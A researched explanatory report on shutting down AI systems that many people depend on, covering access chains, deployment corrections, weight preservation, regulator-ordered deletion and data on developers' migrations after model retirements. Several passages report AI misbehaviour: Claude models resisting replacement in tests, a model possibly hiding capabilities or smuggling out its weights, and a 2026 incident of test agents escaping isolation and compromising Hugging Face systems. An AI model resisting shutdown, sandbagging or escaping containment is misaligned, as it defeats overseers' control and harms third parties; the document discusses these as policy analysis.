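# Shutting down AI systems that many people depend on: when the decision can be reversed, and who should make it

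## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that many people use?

Shutting down an AI system means ending its users' access to it, temporarily or permanently. A *suspension* cuts off access but keeps what is needed to restart the system. A *retirement* ends access on a planned date, which the company announces beforehand in a *deprecation* notice. *Deletion*, the most extreme option, destroys every copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model again. A company can also *restrict* a system without shutting it down, by limiting who can use it, how much, or for what.

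Shutting down an AI system that has few users does little harm. The decision becomes hard once hospitals, software companies and private people have arranged their work around the system, because stopping it is then itself harmful. The system's *dependent users* are the people and organisations that could not replace it at once and would suffer a real loss without it. Whoever decides on a shutdown has to weigh that loss against the danger of keeping the system running.

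### One request, and the places where someone can stop it

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks the assistant in her office software to summarise a file. Her request goes first to the application, which another company built. The application adds its own instructions and forwards the text, with a key that identifies the paying customer, through a programming interface to whoever runs the model. That may be the *developer*, which trained the model, or a *third-party host*, such as a cloud company that serves the developer's model to its own customers. Whichever company runs the model has a copy of its weights loaded onto specialised chips, which use them to turn the text into an answer. The answer travels back the same way.

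Someone can break this chain at every link, with very different effects.

| Where | Who can act | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler's account | Her employer | One person's use | Everyone else's use |
| The application | The company that makes it | The assistant, for all customers of that software | The same model in other products |
| The programming interface | The operator, meaning whoever runs the model for users | One customer, one country or every request | Copies that other companies run |
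| The servers | The owner of the data centre | Everything on those machines | Copies in other data centres |
| The weights | All holders of a copy, acting together | The model, for good | Nothing, unless a copy has escaped them |

Shutting down a model is most complicated when a third party hosts it. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to the service's *Data protection* documentation page, AWS copies each developer's software into a separate account in every region where it offers the service. AWS owns and runs these accounts, and the developer cannot enter them. If a developer turned off its own service, the Bedrock copies would therefore keep running until AWS acted, and contracts determine what AWS must do. For most models, AWS sets its own end dates, which may differ from those that developers such as Anthropic or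 Cohere publish. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock instead follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including exceptions to the notice period for safety or compliance.

Even after a model is retired, a few customers may still be able to use it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* explains that requests to a model fail in all regions after its end date, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Customers can also disable models they have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how a customer can do this by withdrawing the host's access to the key that encrypts the fine-tuned model.

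The same arrangement divides the knowledge needed to decide whether to shut a model down. The developer does not see Bedrock's logs or the customers' prompts. AWS's *Data retention* lists a mode in which AWS staff may review what customers send and receive. Some developers require such review before they allow access to their models, but AWS does not share the content with them. The developer knows the model's weaknesses best, so AWS staff may not know what to look for in the content they review.

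### From limits on use to full shutdown

Public work on what to do about a dangerous model after its release was thin when O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a list of options. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and took much of their approach from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. Their measures fall into five groups:

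- **Users.** The operator blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list (an *allowlist*).
- **Frequency.** It caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications built on the model.
- **Capabilities.** It filters dangerous outputs, stops customers from fine-tuning, retrains the model to suppress a dangerous skill, or shortens the context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once.
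- **Uses.** It bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser.
- **Shutdown.** It pulls the model from the market, cuts the power to the machines, or decommissions the model by destroying its data and systems. It can add a moratorium, so that the model returns only after an independent review.

The last group includes both removing a system from the market, which an operator can reverse by restoring access, and destroying the last copy of its weights, which nobody can reverse.

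Measures short of a shutdown can also disrupt users. Shortening the context window makes every prompt above the new limit fail, so an application that relies on long prompts stops working, just as it would in a shutdown. Some measures also do less than their names suggest. Retraining with human feedback, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove the underlying capability.

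Two of their invented scenarios show how an operator might choose. In one, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and hostile groups then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters, and the company's own model starts to give out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It removes the model entirely until it has repaired and tested it. Exempting approved customers is the obvious way to spare dependent users, but it fails when, as in the second scenario, the operator can no longer be sure who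 is using an approved account.

These are thought experiments in an early framework, and nobody had tried the whole range on a widely used model. The paper leaves open who should hold the authority to act, and it lists the concrete harm of pulling a model among the questions for later research. Parts of the range were already in use, though. OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and from particular internet addresses, and had taken a tool for detecting AI-written text offline because of its low accuracy. Market removal has since become routine as developers retire old models. According to AWS's documentation, they usually withdraw a model once newer versions are available. A much more unusual case came in 2026, when a government order took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

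All of this assumes that someone controls access to the model. An *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, falls outside the framework, and O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions largely unenforceable there. A cloud company may still be able to switch off a customer's copy, since most large-scale AI runs on computing clusters that such companies own. Investigators must first trace the misuse to that copy, which can be difficult. Where developers control their models but partners also hold the weights, O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that require the partners to carry out a developer's decision to restrict or stop a model.

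### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about shutting down an AI system often confuse three questions: whether anyone can stop the system, whether anyone can reverse the shutdown, and whether anyone can undo the harm the system does if it keeps running.

Whether anyone can shut down an AI system depends on what they are trying to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. The process can continue without a model if other programs have already taken in the model's outputs or staff have acted on them. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but it gives a usable checklist for intervening. People must be able to locate the dangerous process, observe what it does and isolate its parts, and someone must have the authority to act. Their ability to intervene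 also depends on how much important functions rely on the system and whether an independent *fallback*, such as a manual procedure or another supplier, can take over. Spare copies can keep a service running through a fault, but each extra copy of a dangerous system is one more to find and stop.

An operator can bring a model back after a shutdown as long as someone has preserved its weights. But restarting the model doesn't restore what users lost while the service was off, so the shutdown may do lasting damage even if the restart is technically perfect.

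Keeping a system running can also cause harm that a later shutdown cannot reverse. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen. Closing the user's account is simple, but shutting down the system cannot retrieve the design once the user has circulated it. New restrictions may still prevent another such case. O'Brien and colleagues also count the theft of a model's weights as irreversible.

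These questions can have different answers, and it is easy to mistake a reassuring answer to one for an answer to all. An ambulance dispatcher may be unable to go a week without a service, even if the company can restart it afterward. Being able to stop the service at any moment is also a poor reason to wait if the harm from leaving it running would be permanent.

### How dependence grows

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a meeting where British foreign ministry officials asked its author that question. The essay lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off: it gains power quickly, it gains power or causes harm unnoticed, it has no single point of failure, other things depend on it, it can defend itself, or it spreads by copying itself and growing. Enough of any one property can be sufficient. For AI, the author expects dependence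 to cause the most immediate trouble. Dependence is also the most ordinary of the six, because it can arise without the system misbehaving.

Dependence starts when people take up a service because it is useful. Companies then integrate it into their products and procedures, sometimes where a failure is dangerous. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected both the number of users and the sensitivity of the uses to grow. They also expected that, as this happened, customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would put more pressure on companies not to restrict their services.

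An organisation then has little reason to pay for a second supplier or a manual routine that nobody uses, and its staff lose the skills they no longer practise. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority over the system and its physical access to the switch but have no workable way of doing without the system, which makes its right to withdraw nominal. They do not think this is inevitable, and they name retained human expertise, independent fallbacks and rehearsed transitions as remedies.

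Good engineering also makes a system harder to shut down, because software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw and plan for someone cutting the power to a machine. People who depend on the system for their livelihood, comfort or safety also have a reason to resist its removal. The essay asks who the "we" in its title is, which is a fair question because the people who would shut a system down are often not the people who would bear the consequences. The essay also suggests that emotional attachment to AI systems may create as much resistance as economic need.

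An AI system is easier to shut down before many other products rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter in 2016, after 16 hours, because its messages had become toxic. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, in 2022, after three days, because it produced confident falsehoods. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. By contrast, when AWS withdraws a model from Bedrock, it now allows a closing period of six months for most models and 45 days for others. Customers have to change their own application code in that time, since AWS does not move them to a newer model automatically.

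O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more applications relied on it. Two quick withdrawals cannot prove that, and we can learn little from them about how a company behaves when a large part of its revenue and its customers' operations depends on the model.

### Learning more while stopping costs more

The longer an AI system runs, the more its operator may learn about its dangers, but the more disruptive a shutdown becomes. On the day of release, shutting the system down causes little disruption, but there is little evidence to justify it. There may be plenty of evidence years later, when hospitals and offices rely on the system for their work.

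In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this problem, which he called the "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow (as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

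Collingridge also proposed ways to deal with the problem, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers mostly cite him for stating it. He used the term *entrenchment* for a developed technology's growing resistance to change, and *control cost* for the cost of applying a remedy when a decision turns out to be mistaken. Since nobody can foresee all the mistakes, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected at low cost. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that rely on specialised infrastructure, even at some loss of efficiency. For an AI service, the control cost includes the losses of its dependent users, and the operator that chose how to build and sell the service does not bear most of those losses. Collingridge wanted the affected people to have a say, but Genus and Stirling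 find that he never explained how to identify them or give them real influence.

Experience refutes the strict form of the dilemma, which would make it impossible to control any technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites car exhaust, civil aviation and nuclear power, Collingridge's own leading example, as counterexamples. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road, but they did eventually make manufacturers clean them up. Control worked best where the way a technology did harm was already familiar, or where a fairly small number of competent organisations could build layers of safety into their systems. The article counts technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the harder cases, and that description fits general-purpose AI models reasonably well. It also says that controlling a technology after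 it has begun to do harm works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible and causes no sudden collapse.

Time does not guarantee knowledge either. Alongside Collingridge, the same article discusses an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure leads officials to respond to that uncertainty by allowing larger catches, so fleets take too much. An AI system with many dependent users invites the same bias. By the time there is a long record to examine, most of the people examining it have reasons to hope the danger is small.

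## Which parts of a shutdown can be undone?

Stored weights can bring back a model, but the service people relied on also included machines, software, customers' own versions of the model, old conversations and users' habits. Some of these cost much more to keep than others, and some start to disappear as soon as access ends.

| What must come back | What it takes to keep | How quickly it goes |
|---|---|---|
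| Weights | Storage and security for at least one copy | Not at all, if someone looks after the copy |
| Serving software and hardware | Engineers who maintain the old software, and chips that stand ready | The chips go as soon as another model needs them; the software stops fitting as the systems around it change |
| Customers' fine-tuned versions | Storage for each version, and the key to any that the customer has encrypted | Not at all while host and customer both keep their part; at once if either deletes it |
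| Stored conversations | Storage, within the limits of privacy law | The text lasts, but a newer model may take over the conversation |
| Integrations | Old application code that someone still tests | Within weeks or months, as customers rewrite their code for a replacement |
| Users' habits | Continued use | From the first day, and faster if there is a good substitute |
| Trust and market position | Warning, explanation and a believable date of return | Unevenly; a customer who has signed with a competitor may stay away for years |

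### From stored weights to a working service

Weights are cheap to store. The blog essay *Model weight preservation* cites estimates from three chatbots, each of which put the cost of keeping one copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. These estimates are weak evidence, but Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also describes preservation as "low-cost". A copy of the weights is useful only if the developer also keeps the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect) and the code that runs it.

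Running an old model costs far more than storing it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes two expenses, though he does not know even roughly how large they are. Engineers have to keep the model compatible with systems that go on changing. The operator must also either keep machines ready for occasional requests, which is expensive, or load the model for each request, which is slow. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public is roughly proportional to the number of models, and its *Model deprecations* page says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. An operator that wants a retired model back must therefore take chips from a newer one or find more.

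A very quick reversal avoids most of this trouble. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* reports that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025 and reversed the decision within 24 hours. After a longer absence, there is more to restore. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it moved users' conversations, projects and the custom assistants they had built to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models by default. Users kept their text, but if GPT-4o returned now, it would have to continue conversations that its successors had partly written.

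A fine-tuned version of a model is a separate set of weights, and on a service such as Bedrock the host stores it. To restore a customer's version along with the original model, the host must also have kept the customer's version. A customer who still has the training examples can use them to fine-tune a different model, but must test the result from the beginning.

Integrations cause a similar problem. Anthropic tells customers to move to a replacement well before the retirement date. Those who do so write new code and tests, and often adjust their instructions to suit the replacement. Restoring the old model would help customers who had not finished moving, but the others would have to migrate again to use it.

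Some users switch to a competitor. *Sources* describes a Texas teacher who had built a companion on GPT-4o. After losing the model, she transferred the companion's memories to Anthropic's Claude, cancelled her $20 monthly subscription and paid $130 for an Anthropic plan. One person's choice shows only that this can happen, but a user who has rebuilt something personal on a competitor's service has little reason to rebuild it again if the first company restores the model.

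The closest evidence on how a shutdown affects a whole market comes from oil. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, Perez (2026) reports that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of the damage may have come from the disaster rather than the halt. Still, a rig under contract elsewhere does not return the day a ban ends, and a company that has signed with another AI supplier is similarly bound by its contract.

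### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want old models for comparison. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. "Most speculatively", Anthropic wrote, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

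The company also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. It tried this first with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

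Such an interview may not reveal much. Mowshowitz quotes people who had talked with Sonnet 3.6 at length and did not believe neutrality was typical of it. Some of them wanted outside interviewers. He is reluctant to treat either version as the real one, since a model adapts to whoever is talking to it. Anthropic concedes that the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

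Anthropic promises little beyond storage. It does not commit to acting on what a model says in its interview or to making retired models available again, though it hopes to make them available at some point. The announcement does not mention customers' fine-tuned versions. Mowshowitz points out that the guarantee ends if the company ceases to exist, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights. The law does not fill these gaps. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies what must be preserved or when the system may run again.

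Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole procedure. Anthropic normally keeps a retired model but does not let the public use it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes an exception for Opus 3, which paying subscribers can still use and developers can apply to access through the API. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

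Opus 3 shows that a company can offer an old model on reduced terms without fully supporting it. Anthropic kept the model running and did not have to revive it from storage, so the case does not test whether a shutdown can be reversed. The company did not promise the same for later models and continued to retire them, including the original Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

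Anthropic's customers have a document they can hold the company to, but OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject is much more casual. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a farewell post to GPT-4, quoted by LatestLY, that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The statement covers only GPT-4 and makes no commitment about running it. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

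### When the stored copy is the danger

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants that Anthropic has a considerable case for its policy but thinks the company overlooked a counterargument. Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release. He considers those tests badly flawed, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a release. He imagines someone discovering that a future Claude model, already in use for some time, is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down fast. If the company then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out.

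In that situation, suspending the model and storing its weights looks reversible but is more dangerous than deleting it, because it leaves open a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Deletion is irreversible too, but it removes that route to disaster. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case. Because he finds the case plausible, he also concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

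A reader of his essay suggested, as a compromise, that Anthropic move the weights to a high-security facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study the model there, and set a date for permanent deletion.

A model stored offline can't escape while nobody runs it, because weights on a disk do nothing. An insider could still steal the weights, though one guarded copy offers fewer chances for theft than copies on a cloud company's servers in every region. The main risk comes from research, because people have to run a model to learn why it is dangerous, and isolation can fail. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They broke out to the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A facility with no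 physical connection to any network would be much harder to escape, so the incident is mainly evidence against ordinary test environments, but it also gives reason to doubt a developer's confidence in its own containment.

A deletion date limits how long the risk lasts, but someone has to choose the date before knowing how long the research will take, and people who value the model will ask for extensions. If a thief already has a copy, destroying the developer's copy mostly hurts the people trying to build defences against the stolen one. The developer will also still know how to train a similar model after deleting this one.

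*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". An unconditional promise to preserve weights might help a company bargain with a model whose aims conflict with the company's, but the essay doubts that anyone would believe such a promise and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. Anthropic's announcement contains no such exception. Adding one would sacrifice little, because the developer of an ordinary retired model normally runs a more capable successor, which a thief would rather have. Häggström's objection matters for the rare model that a company shuts down because it is dangerous. For such a model, the sensible default is to keep a single offline copy and require someone to justify keeping it.

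### Preservation for the model's own sake

The most disputed of Anthropic's reasons is model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has interests that people ought to respect. *Model weight preservation* supports the policy as a precedent and as a habit of avoiding irreversible acts, but argues that storage would do little for an AI system even if it has such interests.

Much depends on whether a being later created from stored weights would be the same one that was shut down. If someone kept your DNA after your death and later used it to create a person with your genes, you would not have survived, and that person's happy life would not make up for wrongs done to you. The essay suggests that stored weights may be like DNA in this respect. Unlike a person's genes, a model's weights contain most of its psychology. But an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not help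 you to survive either.

The being might instead be a particular set of chips running the model. To preserve it, Anthropic would have to set those chips aside permanently. The three chatbots estimated that doing this for all the hardware that runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much as storing one copy. The being might also be a single conversation, which may pass through several machines. It is not obvious that a file of weights on one disk would continue that conversation. The view most favourable to storage is that a being can survive through copies it causes to exist. Even on that view, a stored copy might help only its own line of copies.

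These doubts also weaken the safety argument. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 pleaded against its replacement and misbehaved to avoid it when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if the company handles it considerately. But a model that did not regard storage as survival would have no reason to feel reassured. Häggström rejects the whole approach, arguing that if a developer has to choose its policies so as not to provoke a model, it should never have deployed that model. Mowshowitz replies in effect that later models will learn how their developers treated earlier ones, so treating models well is worthwhile whether or not any model has feelings.

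The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses the welfare reason for archiving weights as science fiction, because current models retain nothing from one request to the next. He still fully supports archiving the weights. Users and researchers have enough at stake to justify this inexpensive precaution, so the policy does not depend on settling whether retired models experience anything.

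### Deletion by order of a regulator

A regulator can also force a developer to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces its first use to the FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithm that originated even partly from data it had taken from Facebook users.

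In 2021 the FTC applied this remedy to face recognition in a case against Everalbum, which made a photo app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company switched on face recognition for most users without asking, gave them no way to turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The commissioners voted 4–0 for a settlement that gave Everalbum ninety days to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures, and required it to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

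Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest. Google had earlier paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations, but both had kept the technology they built with the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, explains that training spreads the influence of the data throughout the model, so a company that deletes only the source files keeps what it gained from them. If the penalty is lower than the price of a licence, it is rational for a company to break the rules.

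*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal article on copyright, notes that destroying a model adds little to a permanent ban on its use except irreversibility, and wastes the computation used to train it. Under a ban, the company could store the model until the law changed or the owners of the data agreed to a licence. The advantage of destruction is that nobody has to trust the company not to use the stored model. In its 2024 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC obtained both deletion and a ban. Rite Aid had to delete its face-recognition data and the models derived from it within 45 days, and may not use such systems in its shops for five years.

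Developers can sometimes remove the effect of bad data without losing the whole system. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes training several smaller models on separate portions of the data and averaging their results. If one portion is tainted, the developer can drop the model trained on it. That would spare people who depend on the system a full shutdown, but the developer has to build the system this way from the start. Other methods remove the data's influence only approximately, and someone then has to measure how much remains.

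Proving deletion is also difficult. Perez observes that in both the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases, the regulator relied on the company's sworn word. Weights are quick to copy, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. The face-recognition company Clarifai is a recent example. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave it nearly three million user photos without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Nobody outside the company knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

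The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced on 30 March 2026, did not include deletion. That day Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) took this as a sign that the agency may give up the remedy. None of these cases involved a general-purpose model that hospitals or offices had arranged their work around, so they offer little guidance on how a regulator would treat dependent users.

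### What continued use makes permanent

As AI agents gain tools and permissions, more of their output takes effect before anyone has read it. Perez mentions agents that could sell off an investment portfolio or erase a file system. Shutting down such an agent prevents further sales or deletions but does not reverse earlier ones. Reversing a sale depends on the buyer and the market, and erased files can be recovered only if someone made a backup that the agent could not reach.

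The longer a model is in service, the more opportunities thieves also have to copy its weights, and each new host gives them another place to copy from. After a theft, the developer can still suspend or delete its own copies, but neither affects the stolen one, which the thief can train further until investigators no longer recognise it.

Skills disappear more slowly, so the loss is easy to miss. An insurer whose claims handlers stopped reading whole files last month can return to the old routine tomorrow, though claims would take longer. After ten years, the handlers who knew how to judge a file unaided may have left. The insurer would then have to train new handlers with nobody to teach them, and bringing back the assistant would only delay that training.

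## What happens to software and organisations when a model is withdrawn?

When a developer retires a model, an application's requests to it fail until someone switches the application to another model and makes any other changes the replacement requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now retire models every few months, which has produced a good deal of evidence about how users cope. These cases are fairly mild because users get a warning and usually a replacement, whereas in an emergency shutdown they might get neither.

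### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

All three companies publish their retirement dates and rules in their online documentation. The table shows OpenAI's as of November 2026, Anthropic's as of early December, and Google's as of June, as given in *Gemini deprecations*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | An "earliest possible" date, then an exact date at some later point |
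| Warning | Email to active customers, and a web page | Email to active customers of its own service, and a web page | Release notes and a web page |
| Replacement | Named for almost every model | Named for every model | Named for most models |
| On the day | The standard service rejects requests | Requests return a "not found" error | The model's address disappears |
| Afterwards | Some customers may be able to pay for continued access | Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to restore public access | No stated provision |

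OpenAI reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had dropped that sentence by November. Anthropic lists no safety exception to its promise of 60 days' notice. That promise covers only retirements, though, so Anthropic could suspend a model instead if it discovered a dangerous flaw.

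The companies' practice does not always match these rules. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Three months is half the notice OpenAI promises, unless it counts these as specialised variants, and it gives no reason. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but most of its notices since then have been only slightly longer than the minimum.

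Recommended replacements can also change while customers are preparing to switch, or be scheduled for shutdown themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.5 as the substitute for GPT-4, which was due to be shut down in October. By August the recommended substitute was GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers who had already tested GPT-5.5 had to decide whether to test again. Also in June, Google recommended that users of its video model Veo 3.0 move to a preview version of Veo 3.1. At the end of September, Google set a shutdown date for that preview about three weeks away, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation.

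Some organisations use a model through another company, which may give them less warning. DigitalOcean, which hosts models, emails customers 14 days before it retires one, though it may adjust this to fit the schedules of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Make, which sells tools for automating office work, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to find and change each one themselves.

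Even a long warning may reach someone who does not know what to do about it. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the help forum of the business software company Zoho, a customer shared an email from OpenAI giving a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants. The customer used the API through Zoho's software, and asked what the email meant for users like them and what they should do.

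### How late users react

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from Myongji University in Seoul, provides the most detailed evidence on whether these warnings work. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for *commits* (recorded changes to a program), combining the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "model_not_found". The search returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects, dating from 2024 to September 2026.

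Kim then compared the commits with the announcement and shutdown dates on the three companies' own pages, and matched 5,139 commits to an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that were already offline, and the timing results are based on this group.

Two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed closely on most questions, and judged that only 62% of the commits were real migrations away from a retired model. The others included routine updates to lists of models, moves *to* the model in question, and unrelated changes that mentioned its name. These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after them, so Kim gave the early commits less weight. This raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence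 interval 79% to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

Kim's abstract says these late migrations came after the application had started to fail, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Of the genuine migrations after a shutdown, the two researchers classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some programmers may have stopped using the model months before deleting its name. Others may have had an application that nobody was using, or may have fixed a failure without describing it. So the 82% measures lateness, and the share of applications that broke is probably a good deal lower.

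Kim's method of finding commits may also exaggerate how late programmers switch. A programmer who switches early because a newer model is better has little reason to write "retired" or "model_not_found" in the description, but someone repairing a failure does have a reason. Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, which leaves out everyone who had already switched by then. On the other hand, projects that were never repaired do not appear. The estimate therefore describes people who reacted to a retirement and recorded it, and we do not know what share of a model's users they are.

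### Does longer notice help?

When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations came after the shutdown, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave one year's notice for the Assistants API. In the week after Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, fixes arrived at 25 times their usual weekly rate for each model, while the rate for the Assistants API about doubled.

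Kim also estimated the relationship across commits with a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome was whether a migration came after the shutdown:

log(odds of a late migration) = constant − 1.36 × log(days of notice)

On this estimate, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%. Kim reports very little statistical uncertainty, but calculated it by treating each project as an independent observation. Notice length varies only between retirements, and there were only about a dozen to compare. When Kim compared whole retirements instead, the relationship was weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (correlation −0.53, p = 0.06).

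Within the range of two to six months, longer notice had no clear benefit. Claude 3 Haiku had 60 days' notice and 86% of migrations were late, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 114 days' notice and 98% were late. Among OpenAI models with about six months' notice, the share of late migrations ranged from 59% for a preview of GPT-4 Turbo to 97% for a preview of GPT-4 with image input.

The case for a full year's notice rests mainly on the Assistants API, which is unusual in two ways. It was an entire interface, so users had to rewrite code to leave it, and the size of that job may have prompted them to plan. It also closed on 26 August 2026, only about a month before Kim's data end. Across all retirements, only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of the shutdown. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share will eventually rise to somewhat over a third, which would still be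 far better than the results for 60-day notices.

Long notice seems to work less well when the shutdown date can change. Google first published an earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and in early March postponed it to 1 June. Users moved off the model at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, with no rush before either date and no surge in repairs afterwards. Kim cannot tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or these projects depended on it less.

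### How applications fail, and what it takes to repair them

In the simplest failure, the application receives an error and a feature stops working. One programmer in Kim's sample reported that a tool for writing sales messages still found people to contact but failed on every draft.

Other failures are harder to notice. Programmers often write code that catches an error and shows the user an apology, an empty result or a demonstration answer instead, which can hide the fact that a model has been withdrawn. The two researchers found such silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%. In one, an application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another, an analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a medical or financial product, a silent failure could be more dangerous than an obvious one, because staff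 would keep acting on the results.

Changing the model's name may not be enough either, because some replacements reject settings that the old model accepted. Anthropic, for example, has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its interface. An application that still sends this setting will still fail, but with a different error.

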